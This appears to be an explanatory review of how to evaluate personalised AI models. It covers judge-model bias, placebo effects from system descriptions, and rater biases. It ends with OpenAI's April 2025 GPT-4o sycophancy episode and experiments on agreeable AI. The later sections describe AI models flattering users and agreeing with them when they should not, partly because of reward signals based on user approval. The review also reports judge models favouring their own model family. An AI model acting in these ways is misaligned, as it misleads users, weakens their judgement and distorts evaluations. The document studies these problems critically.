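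This comparison unfairly favours the judge. The raters' figure is the average correlation between two individual raters, whereas the judge's figure is its correlation with the mean of all three raters, which contains less noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.56, so a fourth human rater should correlate with that mean at about √(0.298 × 0.56), or 0.41.

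| Task | Two human raters | A fourth rater and the mean of three (estimated) | Judge model and the mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image** | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| **Job message** | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| **Acronyms** | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

By these estimates, the judge did better than another person would have on the image task, which had a target to compare against, and about half as well as another person on the other two. The judge saw the job description and the participants' instructions, while the raters saw only the message, which may explain some of the shortfall on the job messages.

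The judge may also have favoured its own model family. It scored GPT-family submissions 0.33 points higher than the raters did and Claude-family submissions 0.15 points higher, though the difference between these gaps was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Its scores correlated with the raters' at 0.48 for Claude submissions but only 0.18 for GPT ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of eight judge models in medical evaluation, found that they favoured their own answers even when the models' names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%.

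Such favouritism could exaggerate the difference between strong and weak models, because GPT-5 was the strongest model in the GPT family. Each of the three descriptions was used equally often with both families, so the favouritism could not create a difference between descriptions.

### Ratings and quality

Before use, the oversold group rated the model higher than the undersold group did.

| | Oversold | Accurate description | Undersold | Oversold–undersold gap, in standard deviations |
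|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness (1–5)** | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| **Perceived intelligence (1–7)** | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from the unflattering description, which lowered the average rating by 0.54 points compared with an accurate description. The flattering description raised it by only 0.13. Morabito and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. With a strict correction for their six comparisons between groups, the intelligence gap would have remained significant but the usefulness gap would not.

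The paper's account of the procedure puts the first survey before the landing page, which is probably a wording error. In that order, the description could not have caused these gaps. The rest of the paper assumes that the landing page came first, and a gap as large as the one in perceived intelligence would rarely arise by chance.

Morabito and colleagues report that after the three tasks, the undersold group's ratings had risen and the oversold group's had fallen, which narrowed the gap between them but did not close it. They give no significance test for the remaining gap, so the evidence that the effect lasts is weaker than the evidence that it exists at the start.

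The design may also make any lasting effect look smaller than it is. Two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in their family and none used the strongest, while the reverse was true of the undersold group. If oversold users still gave higher ratings at the end, they did so despite having worse models on average.

This imbalance makes some other results harder to interpret. On the acronym task, participants given the oversold description sent more and shorter messages, and their entries stayed closer to the model's wording. The researchers attribute these differences to the description, but people may also re-prompt more often because their model is weak.

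In a regression that included both model strength and description, each step up in the real model's strength raised the submissions' rubric score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step towards a more flattering description raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.28). But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the oversold and undersold groups is roughly −0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations, which includes both of the gaps in ratings before use. The study is therefore good evidence that the model affected quality, but much weaker evidence that the description did not.

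### Did users ignore quality?

The paper's boldest conclusion is that users' impressions change because of their experience of the interaction, not because of the output. It is based on six regressions, each using one predictor to explain the change in one rating. The coefficients are standardised, so they can be read as correlations.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in perceived intelligence |
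|---|---|---|
| **Task performance (rubric score)** | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| **Expectations met** | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| **Change in confidence** | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The two coefficients for task performance were not significant, and the other four were (p < 0.001).

The strong results for expectations are not very surprising, because a user who says that a model exceeded her expectations and then rates it higher than she did at the start has said much the same thing twice. Morabito and colleagues reply that the questions used different scales and came at different times, and that confidence is a fully independent predictor because it concerns the user's own ability. Yet the confidence items also mention the chatbot, as in "I believe I succeeded at the message writing task using the chatbot." A user in a good mood could easily score high on all of these measures.

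The study might also have missed a real link between quality and ratings. The rubric scores were noisy, especially for messages and acronyms, which would weaken any correlation. Quality might also affect ratings only indirectly, through confidence. Participants who performed better gained slightly more confidence (r = 0.21), and those who gained confidence tended to raise their usefulness ratings (r = 0.47). If this were the only route, the expected correlation would be 0.21 × 0.47, or about 0.10, which a study of 162 people would miss about three times in four.

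The regressions predict how much a rating changed, not the final rating. Suppose one participant expects an excellent model, gets excellent results and rates it 6 both times. Another expects a poor model, gets mediocre results and moves from 3 to 4. The second participant's rating changed more, although the first had better results and gave the higher final rating. Performance could therefore be unrelated to the change in ratings but still related to the final ratings, a relationship the paper doesn't report.

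Users may also have had good reasons to disagree with the rubric. It scored only the final submission, which the user and the model had produced together. A good writer can improve a weak model's draft enough to get a high score, but has no reason to credit the model for it. A user who needed fifteen attempts to get a decent acronym could reasonably rate the model as less useful than a user who needed two would, even if their acronyms were equally good. The rubric also included criteria that participants were not aiming for. They were competing to be funniest, but amusement was only one of the four criteria, and a set of entries including "Cat Rabbit Turtle Watermelon" still averaged 2.83 out of 5.

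None of the ratings was about personalisation, so they are not user self-ratings in the sense used here. They may not even be a rough substitute, because in *Tailored to you*, perceptions of the model's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use over five days than on whether the model was personalised.

### Adaptation that never happened

An earlier study, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), did ask users about adaptation. Participants unscrambled words online, supposedly with help from an AI system that adjusted the difficulty, but the difficulty was never adjusted.

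In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255 of them. They told one group that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told a second group that an AI would use the webcam to read their heart rate and facial expressions, and would choose puzzles to suit their stress level. They told the third group that nothing would be adapted. Everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

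The group with supposed error-based adaptation had higher expectations of their performance than the control group, and rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam group did not differ significantly from the control group on either rating. Participants solved 71% of the puzzles with supposed error-based adaptation, 68% with the webcam and 71% in the control group, and these differences were not significant. The groups also did not differ in how demanding they found the task.

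Participants also rated how far the puzzles had adapted to their performance and to their stress, on scales from 5 to 35.

| What participants believed | Adapted to my performance | Adapted to my stress |
|---|---|---|
| **No adaptation** | 17.4 | 15.1 |
| **Adaptation to errors** | 23.5 | 16.6 |
| **Adaptation to webcam readings** | 21.3 | 19.1 |

People largely reported the kind of adaptation they had read about. The error-based group rated adaptation to performance 0.90 standard deviations higher than the control group did, and the webcam group rated adaptation to stress 0.63 standard deviations higher than the control group did. A description alone can evidently produce a difference about as large as real personalisation did in *Tailored to you*, although the questions and tasks were very different.

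Part of the difference may come from participants repeating the instructions. The control group had read that the system would not adapt, so they would have contradicted the experimenters by rating it highly. A group that read nothing about adaptation would have been a better comparison. The researchers excluded many people who failed questions about the description, so the results apply to users who read it carefully.

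The second experiment had 100 recruits, 75 of whom were included in the analysis. Each person attempted 40 puzzles with the sham webcam system and 40 without it. This time the webcam description had an effect. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the system and 21.1 without it, and after each round they rated their performance higher with the system. They solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without it. Perceived workload did not differ significantly, and was if anything higher with the sham system.

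Kosch and colleagues report that people with higher expectations of the system tended to solve more puzzles with it. The correlation was modest (0.28 in the second experiment), and the researchers did not randomly assign each person's expectations, so it doesn't show that higher expectations improved performance.

### When descriptions matter less

If a flattering description inflates ratings, an evaluator might hope to cancel the effect with an unflattering one. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of description with a sham system that supposedly adapted a letter-recognition task to users' stress. The researchers told some participants that the system had improved people's performance, and others that it had worsened performance, raised stress and was unreliable. Each participant did the task both when told the system was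 on and when told it was off.

Both groups estimated that they scored higher with the AI. Participants' estimates, averaged across those made before and after the task, were 142 out of 200 with the system on and 130 with it off. The description made little difference to these estimates, although people who had read the negative one agreed less that the AI made the task easier (3.36 against 4.19 out of 7). With 64 people in the analysis, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect of the description.

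Performance improved slightly with the sham system on, which Kosch and colleagues had not found. Accuracy was 90.1% compared with 89.4%, and responses were about 7 milliseconds faster. These gains were far smaller than participants reported.

Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to 90 people online. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This group still expected to do somewhat better overall with the AI (4.59 out of 7, where 4 was neutral), but did not expect significantly more correct answers with it. Those who could continue without passing were more optimistic (5.11). Some people therefore seem to have stayed optimistic because they had not absorbed the negative description.

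This result differs from that of Morabito and colleagues, whose participants were clearly less impressed when the system was described as weaker than it was. Participants made different comparisons in the two studies, which may explain the difference. People may be confident that AI is better than no AI and still accept that GPT-3.5 is worse than GPT-5.

The effect of a product's description can also disappear once people use the product. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use an ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions. The students expected to do much better when the mouse supposedly had AI support, rating their expected performance at about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the plain mouse. After they used it, their ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly between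 descriptions, and their speed and accuracy were about the same. In interviews, however, some described the mouse with supposed predictive AI as smoother or faster.

With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. But a misleading description may affect ratings of a mouse less than ratings of an adaptive puzzle system, because people know how a mouse should feel and see at once whether the pointer lands on the target. Personalisation is more like the puzzles, because a nurse who gets one reply about warfarin cannot easily tell whether her profile changed it.

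Some evidence suggests that labels affect ratings of chatbots even after people have used them. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between a model with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 participants who also saw energy-efficiency labels, those who chose the three-star model reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower. This evidence is weaker than random assignment would give, because participants chose their own model and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

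### Allowing for expectations

Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity from users or measuring their expectations before they start. Measuring expectations takes little effort, but subtracting the initial rating from the final one is a poor correction. Ratings tend to rise when the description undersold the assistant and fall when it oversold it, so subtraction favours whichever assistant was described less favourably. It is better to give everyone the same neutral description, assign them to assistants at random, and use their initial ratings only to make the comparison of final ratings more precise.

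Personalisation is hard to hide from participants, because a reply that mentions the user's job reveals it, but researchers can avoid announcing it. In *Tailored to you*, participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves as an eligibility check, which gave them less reason to expect tailored replies.

Rubric scores need similar protection. *Label Effects* (2026) found that when people and judge models assess how far to trust a text, both rely heavily on labels saying whether it came from a human or an AI. A rubric will not prevent this if the scorer can see the label. Someone scoring personalisation needs to see the user's profile, but not which of two replies the assistant wrote using it.

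## Recipients' ratings of messages matched to their personality

Most expectation effects disappear when users aren't told which replies are personalised, but ratings still depend heavily on the rater. Some people give high scores to nearly everything, and others rarely go above the midpoint. In a study of exercise messages, these differences are hard to separate from an effect of personalisation.

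### Eight messages for the same moment

For *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Dominik Hofer and his colleagues asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and describe each one, including their mood, location, health and exercise plans. For each moment, GPT-4o decided whether to send a message encouraging exercise, and wrote one if so.

It did this eight times per moment, using four methods. One was a plain prompt. The other three used feedback from 210 earlier participants, one as random examples, one as examples from similar situations and one as training data. Each method ran once with the person's Big Five personality scores (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and once without them. With the scores, the model was meant to match its tone to them, for instance by using calming language for someone high in neuroticism.

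The model sent 2,345 messages out of a possible 3,600, or about 26 per person. Participants saw the messages for each moment in random order and rated every one on 21 items. Each person gave more than 500 ratings on average, enough to make some people stop reading closely.

### What reversed items can catch

Four of the items measured perceived personalisation. Participants rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) how personally relevant the message was, how well it fitted the situation, how generic it was and how much it lacked customisation. The last two are reverse-scored, so a 2 for "generic" counts as a 6. Hofer and colleagues credit the items to *Comparing tailored and narrative worksite interventions at increasing colonoscopy adherence in adults*, a trial by Jensen, King and colleagues (2014).

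Reversed items are mainly a defence against acquiescence, which Vigil-Colet, Navarro-González and Morales-Vives describe as a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They do less about halo, a general liking that improves every answer, or about personal habits such as using only the ends of the scale. Suppose a person's unbiased answers would be 5 for "personal" and 3 for "generic":

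| | "Personal" | "Generic" | Average after reversing "generic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased** | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Acquiescence** | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **Halo** | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| **Using the ends of the scale** | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Acquiescence cancels out, but the other two biases survive and look like a more personal message.

Many published scales lack even this protection. Valle and colleagues used two positive items, including "The information in the personalized report seemed to be written personally for me", so people could tell from the question that the report was personalised. *Perceptions of the Values and Outcomes to Improve Cancer Experiences (VOICE) tool* uses a very similar pair and describes the scale as non-validated. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) measures perceived similarity with four positive items, such as "The chatbot thinks like me."

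The eight-item scale in *User perceptions of individually-tailored health information in digital apps* (Ownby, Davenport and Caballero, 2026) also contains only positively worded items. The 275 participants' average ratings for the items ranged from 4.19 to 4.32 out of 5, which leaves little room for a better-tailored text to score higher. A single general factor accounted for 88% of the variance the items shared. Ownby and colleagues interpret this factor as perceived tailoring, but a general liking for the app would produce the same pattern, including the 0.74 correlation between "easy to understand" and "about people like me".

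### Differences within and between people

Suppose Amal and Ben each receive ten messages, some matched to their personality. Amal likes exercise messages and rates all of hers 6, while Ben rates all of his 3.

| | Matched messages | Unmatched messages | Average rating, matched | Average rating, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amal** | 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Ben** | 4 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **All ratings pooled** | 10 | 10 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

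Matched messages score 0.6 points higher in the pooled ratings, although neither person preferred them. The difference exists only because the more generous rater happened to receive more matched messages.

A within-person analysis compares Amal's ratings of matched messages with her ratings of unmatched ones, and finds no difference. A between-person analysis compares people's average ratings with their shares of matched messages. It finds an association here, because Amal has the higher share (60% against 40%) and rates messages 3 points higher. Receiving more matched messages may make people like all the messages more, or Amal may just rate generously.

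Hofer and colleagues estimated both kinds of effect in one statistical model. The table gives the results for ten of their 17 outcomes, in order of average rating.

| Item (1–7) | Average rating | Within-person coefficient | Between-person coefficient | Variance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scared** | 1.25 | −0.02 | −16.2 | 81% |
| **Sad** | 1.36 | 0.06 | −10.7 | 67% |
| **Angry** | 1.53 | −0.04 | −8.0 | 63% |
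| **Annoyed** | 1.84 | −0.07 | −4.3 | 57% |
| **Lacks customisation** | 2.40 | 0.01 | −4.1 | 60% |
| **Generic** | 2.52 | 0.02 | −8.3 | 64% |
| **Personally relevant** | 4.89 | −0.02 | 3.6 | 59% |
| **Fits the situation** | 4.97 | 0.03 | 3.7 | 59% |
| **Professional** | 5.19 | −0.02 | 5.7 | 59% |
| **Appropriate content** | 5.24 | 0.00 | 4.9 | 55% |

Matching a message to the recipient's personality made no detectable difference to the recipient's ratings on any of the 17 outcomes. For personal relevance, the interval around the estimate excludes an average gain of more than about a tenth of a point. The four ways of generating messages did not differ credibly either.

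In comparisons between people, 14 of the 17 outcomes were associated with the share of messages that were matched. People who received a higher share of matched messages found the messages more personal, appropriate and professional, and less generic. The coefficients look very large because they describe a change from no matched messages to only matched ones, which is far more than people's shares varied.

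Differences between people also accounted for 54–81% of the variance in every outcome except perceived empathy, where they accounted for 23%. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the empathy scale, which ran from 0 to 100, may have let people make finer distinctions. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.97 for a person's average over 26 ratings of personal relevance. Such an average would separate generous raters from harsh ones very well, but its reliability doesn't show whether ratings can separate matched messages from unmatched ones.

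### Does adaptation build up through exposure?

Hofer and colleagues propose that people come to feel personality matching through repeated exposure rather than noticing it in a single message. They draw on communication accommodation theory, which holds that people who adjust their speech to each other gradually build rapport. They chose the theory after seeing the results, and say that halo-like general impressions or differences in receptiveness could also explain the results.

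Their interpretation depends on people having had meaningfully different exposure to matched messages. But the share of matched messages ranged only from 40% to 57%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For someone who received 26 messages, 3 points is less than one message, and the whole range spans four or five messages. Everyone also saw matched and unmatched messages mixed in a single session, which is a poor imitation of a developing relationship.

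The researchers did not assign these shares at random. Each version of the model decided for itself whether to send a message, and the versions without personality scores had 1.42 times the odds of sending one. A person's share therefore depends on the situations she described. If all eight versions send a message at all five moments, her share is 50%. But two of the moments might be doubtful, perhaps because she was tired or had just been for a run. If only two of the four matched versions send a message at each of those moments, while all four unmatched versions do, her share falls to 16 out of 36, or 44%. She may well rate every message for those two moments lower, matched or not, because it was a bad time. This cannot explain shares above 50%, but it could produce part of the association without any benefit from matching.

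Hofer and colleagues consider such confounding unlikely, because shares correlated only weakly (below 0.15) with everything they measured about participants and their situations. But the association between share and ratings of positive qualities was also weak. Ratings rose by about 0.4 points between people with the lowest and highest shares, which implies a correlation of only about 0.07. Mood correlated with share at 0.115, and the final model did not control for it. People in a good mood may rate messages more kindly, so mood could account for some of the effect.

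People with higher shares gave lower scores for the reversed item "generic", which counts against yes-saying as the explanation. Yes-saying should have raised their scores for "generic" as well as for "personal". A halo effect fits better, since someone who likes the messages overall will call them personal, professional and not generic. A tendency to use the ends of the scale would produce the same pattern in anyone who already had a favourable opinion. Neither explains by itself why such people had higher shares, though a doubtful situation or a bad mood might. Chance might also be enough, because so few people were at the extremes.

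### A problem with the between-person coefficients

The 0.4-point rise is the difference between people with shares of 40–44% and people with shares of 52.5–57%. The paper calls these groups quartiles, but they appear to be quarters of the range of shares, not of the participants. If shares follow a bell-shaped curve, each of these two groups contains only about six to eight people. People's average ratings of personal relevance have a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points, so the difference between two groups of seven has a standard error of about 0.7. Even with all 90 people in the analysis, the estimated difference in ratings across a gap in shares this wide would have a standard error of about 0.6.

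The model's credible associations for 14 outcomes are therefore surprising, and may result from how it used the shares. Nearly everyone's share was close to 0.48, so multiplying it by a coefficient of 3.6 adds about 1.7 to everyone's predicted rating on the model's internal scale. The coefficient can therefore account for an item's high or low average without reflecting any difference between people with high and low shares.

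If that happened, items with high averages should have positive coefficients, items with low averages should have negative ones, and those with the most extreme averages should tend to have the largest coefficients. The table comes close to this pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between average rating and coefficient across all 16 items rated from 1 to 7. The signs alone would be weak evidence, because halo also raises pleasant items and lowers unpleasant ones. But the model also predicts less negative emotion at higher shares, even though the raw averages for some negative emotions went up. Hofer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the many people who gave negative emotions the lowest score.

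Subtracting the average share from each person's share before fitting the model would test this explanation. The researchers tried standardising the shares, which normally includes that step, but went back to the raw shares because the model ran less reliably with the standardised ones. Until someone repeats the analysis with the average subtracted, the between-person results are weak evidence even of an association.

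Experiments that randomly assigned personalisation give little support to the idea of gradual rapport. In *Tailored to you*, how close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept a fixed style or continually adjusted its style to theirs. People rated the adjusting chatbot as less personal and, by 0.48 standard deviations, less adaptive. Hofer and colleagues plausibly argue that such mimicry fails because it lacks a stable persona, which personality scores could provide, but their study did not test this.

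### Designing a better self-rating

The within-person half of the exercise study is worth copying. When 59% of the variance in ratings lies between people, and assuming adaptation helps everyone about equally, having each person rate both an adapted and a generic reply takes about a fifth as many participants as having each person rate only one. This design also removes differences in how generously people rate, although someone who likes one reply may still rate it higher on every question.

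Comparing single messages would miss any benefit that builds up over time. To detect such a benefit, researchers could randomly assign people to receive either 20% or 80% matched messages over several weeks. Hofer and colleagues call for field studies with randomised exposure. Such a study should fix in advance when messages go out, or at least decide this without using personality scores, so that the share of matched messages no longer depends on the situation.

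Reversed items are worth including in either design. Weijters and Baumgartner (2012) recommend keeping them because they control acquiescence, interrupt careless answering and cover more of what a scale is meant to measure, but warn that they can lower reliability and make a single quality look like several. Some people, for instance, miss a "not" and answer the opposite of what they mean. "The reply could have gone to anyone" is therefore a safer item than "The reply was not personalised".

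Dropping reversed items because the remaining ones agree better would be a mistake. Acquiescence, or yes-saying, pushes all-positive items in the same direction, so it may explain part of their agreement, as the course notes *Acquiescence Bias* point out. However, de la Fuente and Abad (2020), in *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, warn that mixing direct and reversed items is not enough to remove the distortions acquiescence causes. Researchers should at least report the two kinds of item separately, as the exercise study did.

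The exercise study's questions were also poorly suited to detecting the change it made to the messages. Both versions of a message drew on the same detailed description of the person's situation, so both could seem personal and fit the moment well. The personality scores were supposed to change tone and phrasing, but none of the four personalisation items mentioned either. The paper also reports no check on whether the tone had changed. The null result could therefore mean that the scores hardly changed the messages, that people did not care about the change, or that the questions failed to detect it.

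*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study in which users set a chatbot's personality with sliders, came closer. Users rated how well the replies reflected the traits they had selected, from "not at all" to "very accurately", and rated their overall satisfaction separately. Forer's students were likewise more discerning when rating single statements than when rating the whole sketch.

People can still answer specific questions wrongly. Brandt and Wang found, from an analysis of the language, that the chatbot that people judged less adaptive had kept closer to their style over the conversation. A safer question for the nurse is "Did the reply explain anything you already knew?" An evaluator can then compare her answers for adapted and generic replies.

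## User approval and expert testing of the April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users in a small trial had seemed to like it, although some of the company's expert testers had felt something was off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI didn't ask users in the trial about personalisation. But a reply that takes a user's side can easily feel tailored to them, so users' ratings of how well an assistant adapted may partly measure how much it agreed with them.

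### OpenAI's explanation

In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy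 in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before release, the offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also got positive results from an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the positive user results and released the update.

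The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### What outsiders could confirm

People outside OpenAI could see the model's behaviour and its withdrawal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, notes that users complained the model had become obsequious. The causes are harder to check because OpenAI's two posts do not give the size of the trial, its results or the weight of the thumbs signal. The company also called its explanation an "early assessment". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Willison (2025) welcomed the detail in the second post after finding the first "relatively thin", but he did not test OpenAI's account.

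Other data make the explanation plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. Much of this preference was reasonable, since agreeing with a correct claim is helpful. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap widened to 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset designed to study diverse values, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, meaning that people chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often. So approval can reward unwarranted agreement, but how much depends on who is judging and what they have been asked to do.

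The episode is also limited evidence for expert judgement, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. The testers were chatting with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", rather than using a rubric. The formal evaluations, which were closer to rubric scores, didn't detect the problem, and neither did the users.

### Experiments on agreement

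*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026) reports the best-known experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 2,405 people to receive AI replies that either endorsed or condemned one side's behaviour in a personal conflict.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read one reply. The first experiment also varied whether the reply's style was warm or machine-like, and the second whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

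The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeable reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated quality of the reply** | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| **Belief that one was in the right** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
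| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the agreeable AI's replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

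Warmth alone did not significantly change rated quality, so the higher ratings seem to have come from the content of the replies. Users may not notice this influence. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants praised the AI's objectivity about equally often whether or not it had agreed with them.

The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, but its quality ratings are the hardest to interpret. Nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the disapproving model condemned them regardless, so someone who had behaved well could reasonably give it a low score. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, which Cheng and colleagues explain by saying that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Without that condition, the experiments cannot show how much of the difference in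 ratings came from participants favouring agreement and how much from their marking down disapproval.

Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), objects that highly rated online comments may be a poor baseline for how people treat each other, since people flatter too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In a reply with the same title as the letter, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, but note that judgements from online crowdworkers gave similar results. The dispute is about their separate finding that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and doesn't affect the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

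### Later studies with milder comparisons

Two later studies compared agreeable assistants with a less hostile alternative. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Both assistants received the same instructions on tone. Cheng and Lee are co-authors, so this is not a fully independent replication.

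After discussing a personal situation with an AI, 391 participants rated the support they had received. The agreeable AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem, but its rating for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. A halo effect would have raised that rating too, so users seem able to judge comfort and information separately when asked about each.

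In another experiment, 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. These participants were more likely to say that it "understood me best". That judgement is close to what evaluators call perceived personalisation, and agreement alone was enough to produce it. Lee's participants similarly found favourable predictions more personal.

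In a three-week experiment, people felt increasingly understood by an agreeable AI, even though it could not have been getting to know them, because the researchers reset its history after every conversation. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but the experiment suggests that ratings collected over a longer period may have the same bias.

An additional study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues gives reason for caution about the effects on judgement. A single conversation with the agreeable AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. The study measured different outcomes from the *Science* paper, but some of the large effects in that paper may have come from the disapproving replies.

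Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether more agreement keeps raising approval. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini under one of four sets of instructions. Participants rated an "objective" version, which was told to put accuracy before agreement, lower than the ordinary model for respect (by 0.78 points out of 5), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). But they rated two versions told to be more agreeable no higher than the ordinary model, which was already fairly sycophantic on benchmarks. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so the objective version may have lost points for sounding cold.

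In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people replies ranging from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were both highest for replies in the middle of the range. User ratings can therefore reveal blatant flattery, but they are less likely to reveal moderate flattery, which people may experience as good service.

### When information about a user makes replies more agreeable

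An assistant that knows more about its user has more material to agree with. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models with and without a short description of an invented user. A judge model compared each pair of replies, and the table shows how often the judge picked the one written with the description, where 50% means no difference.

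| | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **More emotionally validating** | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| **More tentative wording** | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| **More accepting of the user's framing** | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The descriptions made replies gentler in both settings, but not more accepting of the user's view of the problem. When giving advice, the models challenged that view more often, apparently because the descriptions gave them a basis for an alternative. In moral cases, the descriptions did not change how much responsibility the models assigned to the user.

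Debates gave a different result. After a user disagreed with a model's argument, the judge rated the reply written with a description of the user as more "open" in 72.6% of cases. Kelley and Riedl interpret this as a loss of independence, but the judge's instructions defined openness largely by hedging, questions and acknowledgements, so much of the difference may again be a change of tone. Kelley and Riedl also simulated ten-round debates with one model. Adding a description of the user did not significantly increase how often the model abandoned its position. The model did so more often only when the simulated user also argued from personal experience, which changed the arguments as well as the information about the user.

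Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clearer effect on substance. They wrote 3,298 messages to elicit inappropriate agreement with particular invented users, and tested 14 models. Putting the matching user's profile directly before the message raised such agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference. Kelley and Riedl chose their descriptions at random, which may be why they found less change in substance. The risk seems greatest when the profile is relevant to the opinion the user is expressing, which is also when personalisation could help most.

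### In defence of users' ratings

A user who rates a warm, supportive reply highly may be right. If the nurse has just made a mistake at work and wants reassurance before she goes through what happened, a reply that starts with her feelings fits her better than one that starts with a list of errors. An outside rater who takes points off for validation would misjudge what she needs. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who value the model's agreeableness as support or compare it to a technique in psychotherapy, alongside others who say that constant approval makes the feedback meaningless. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic.

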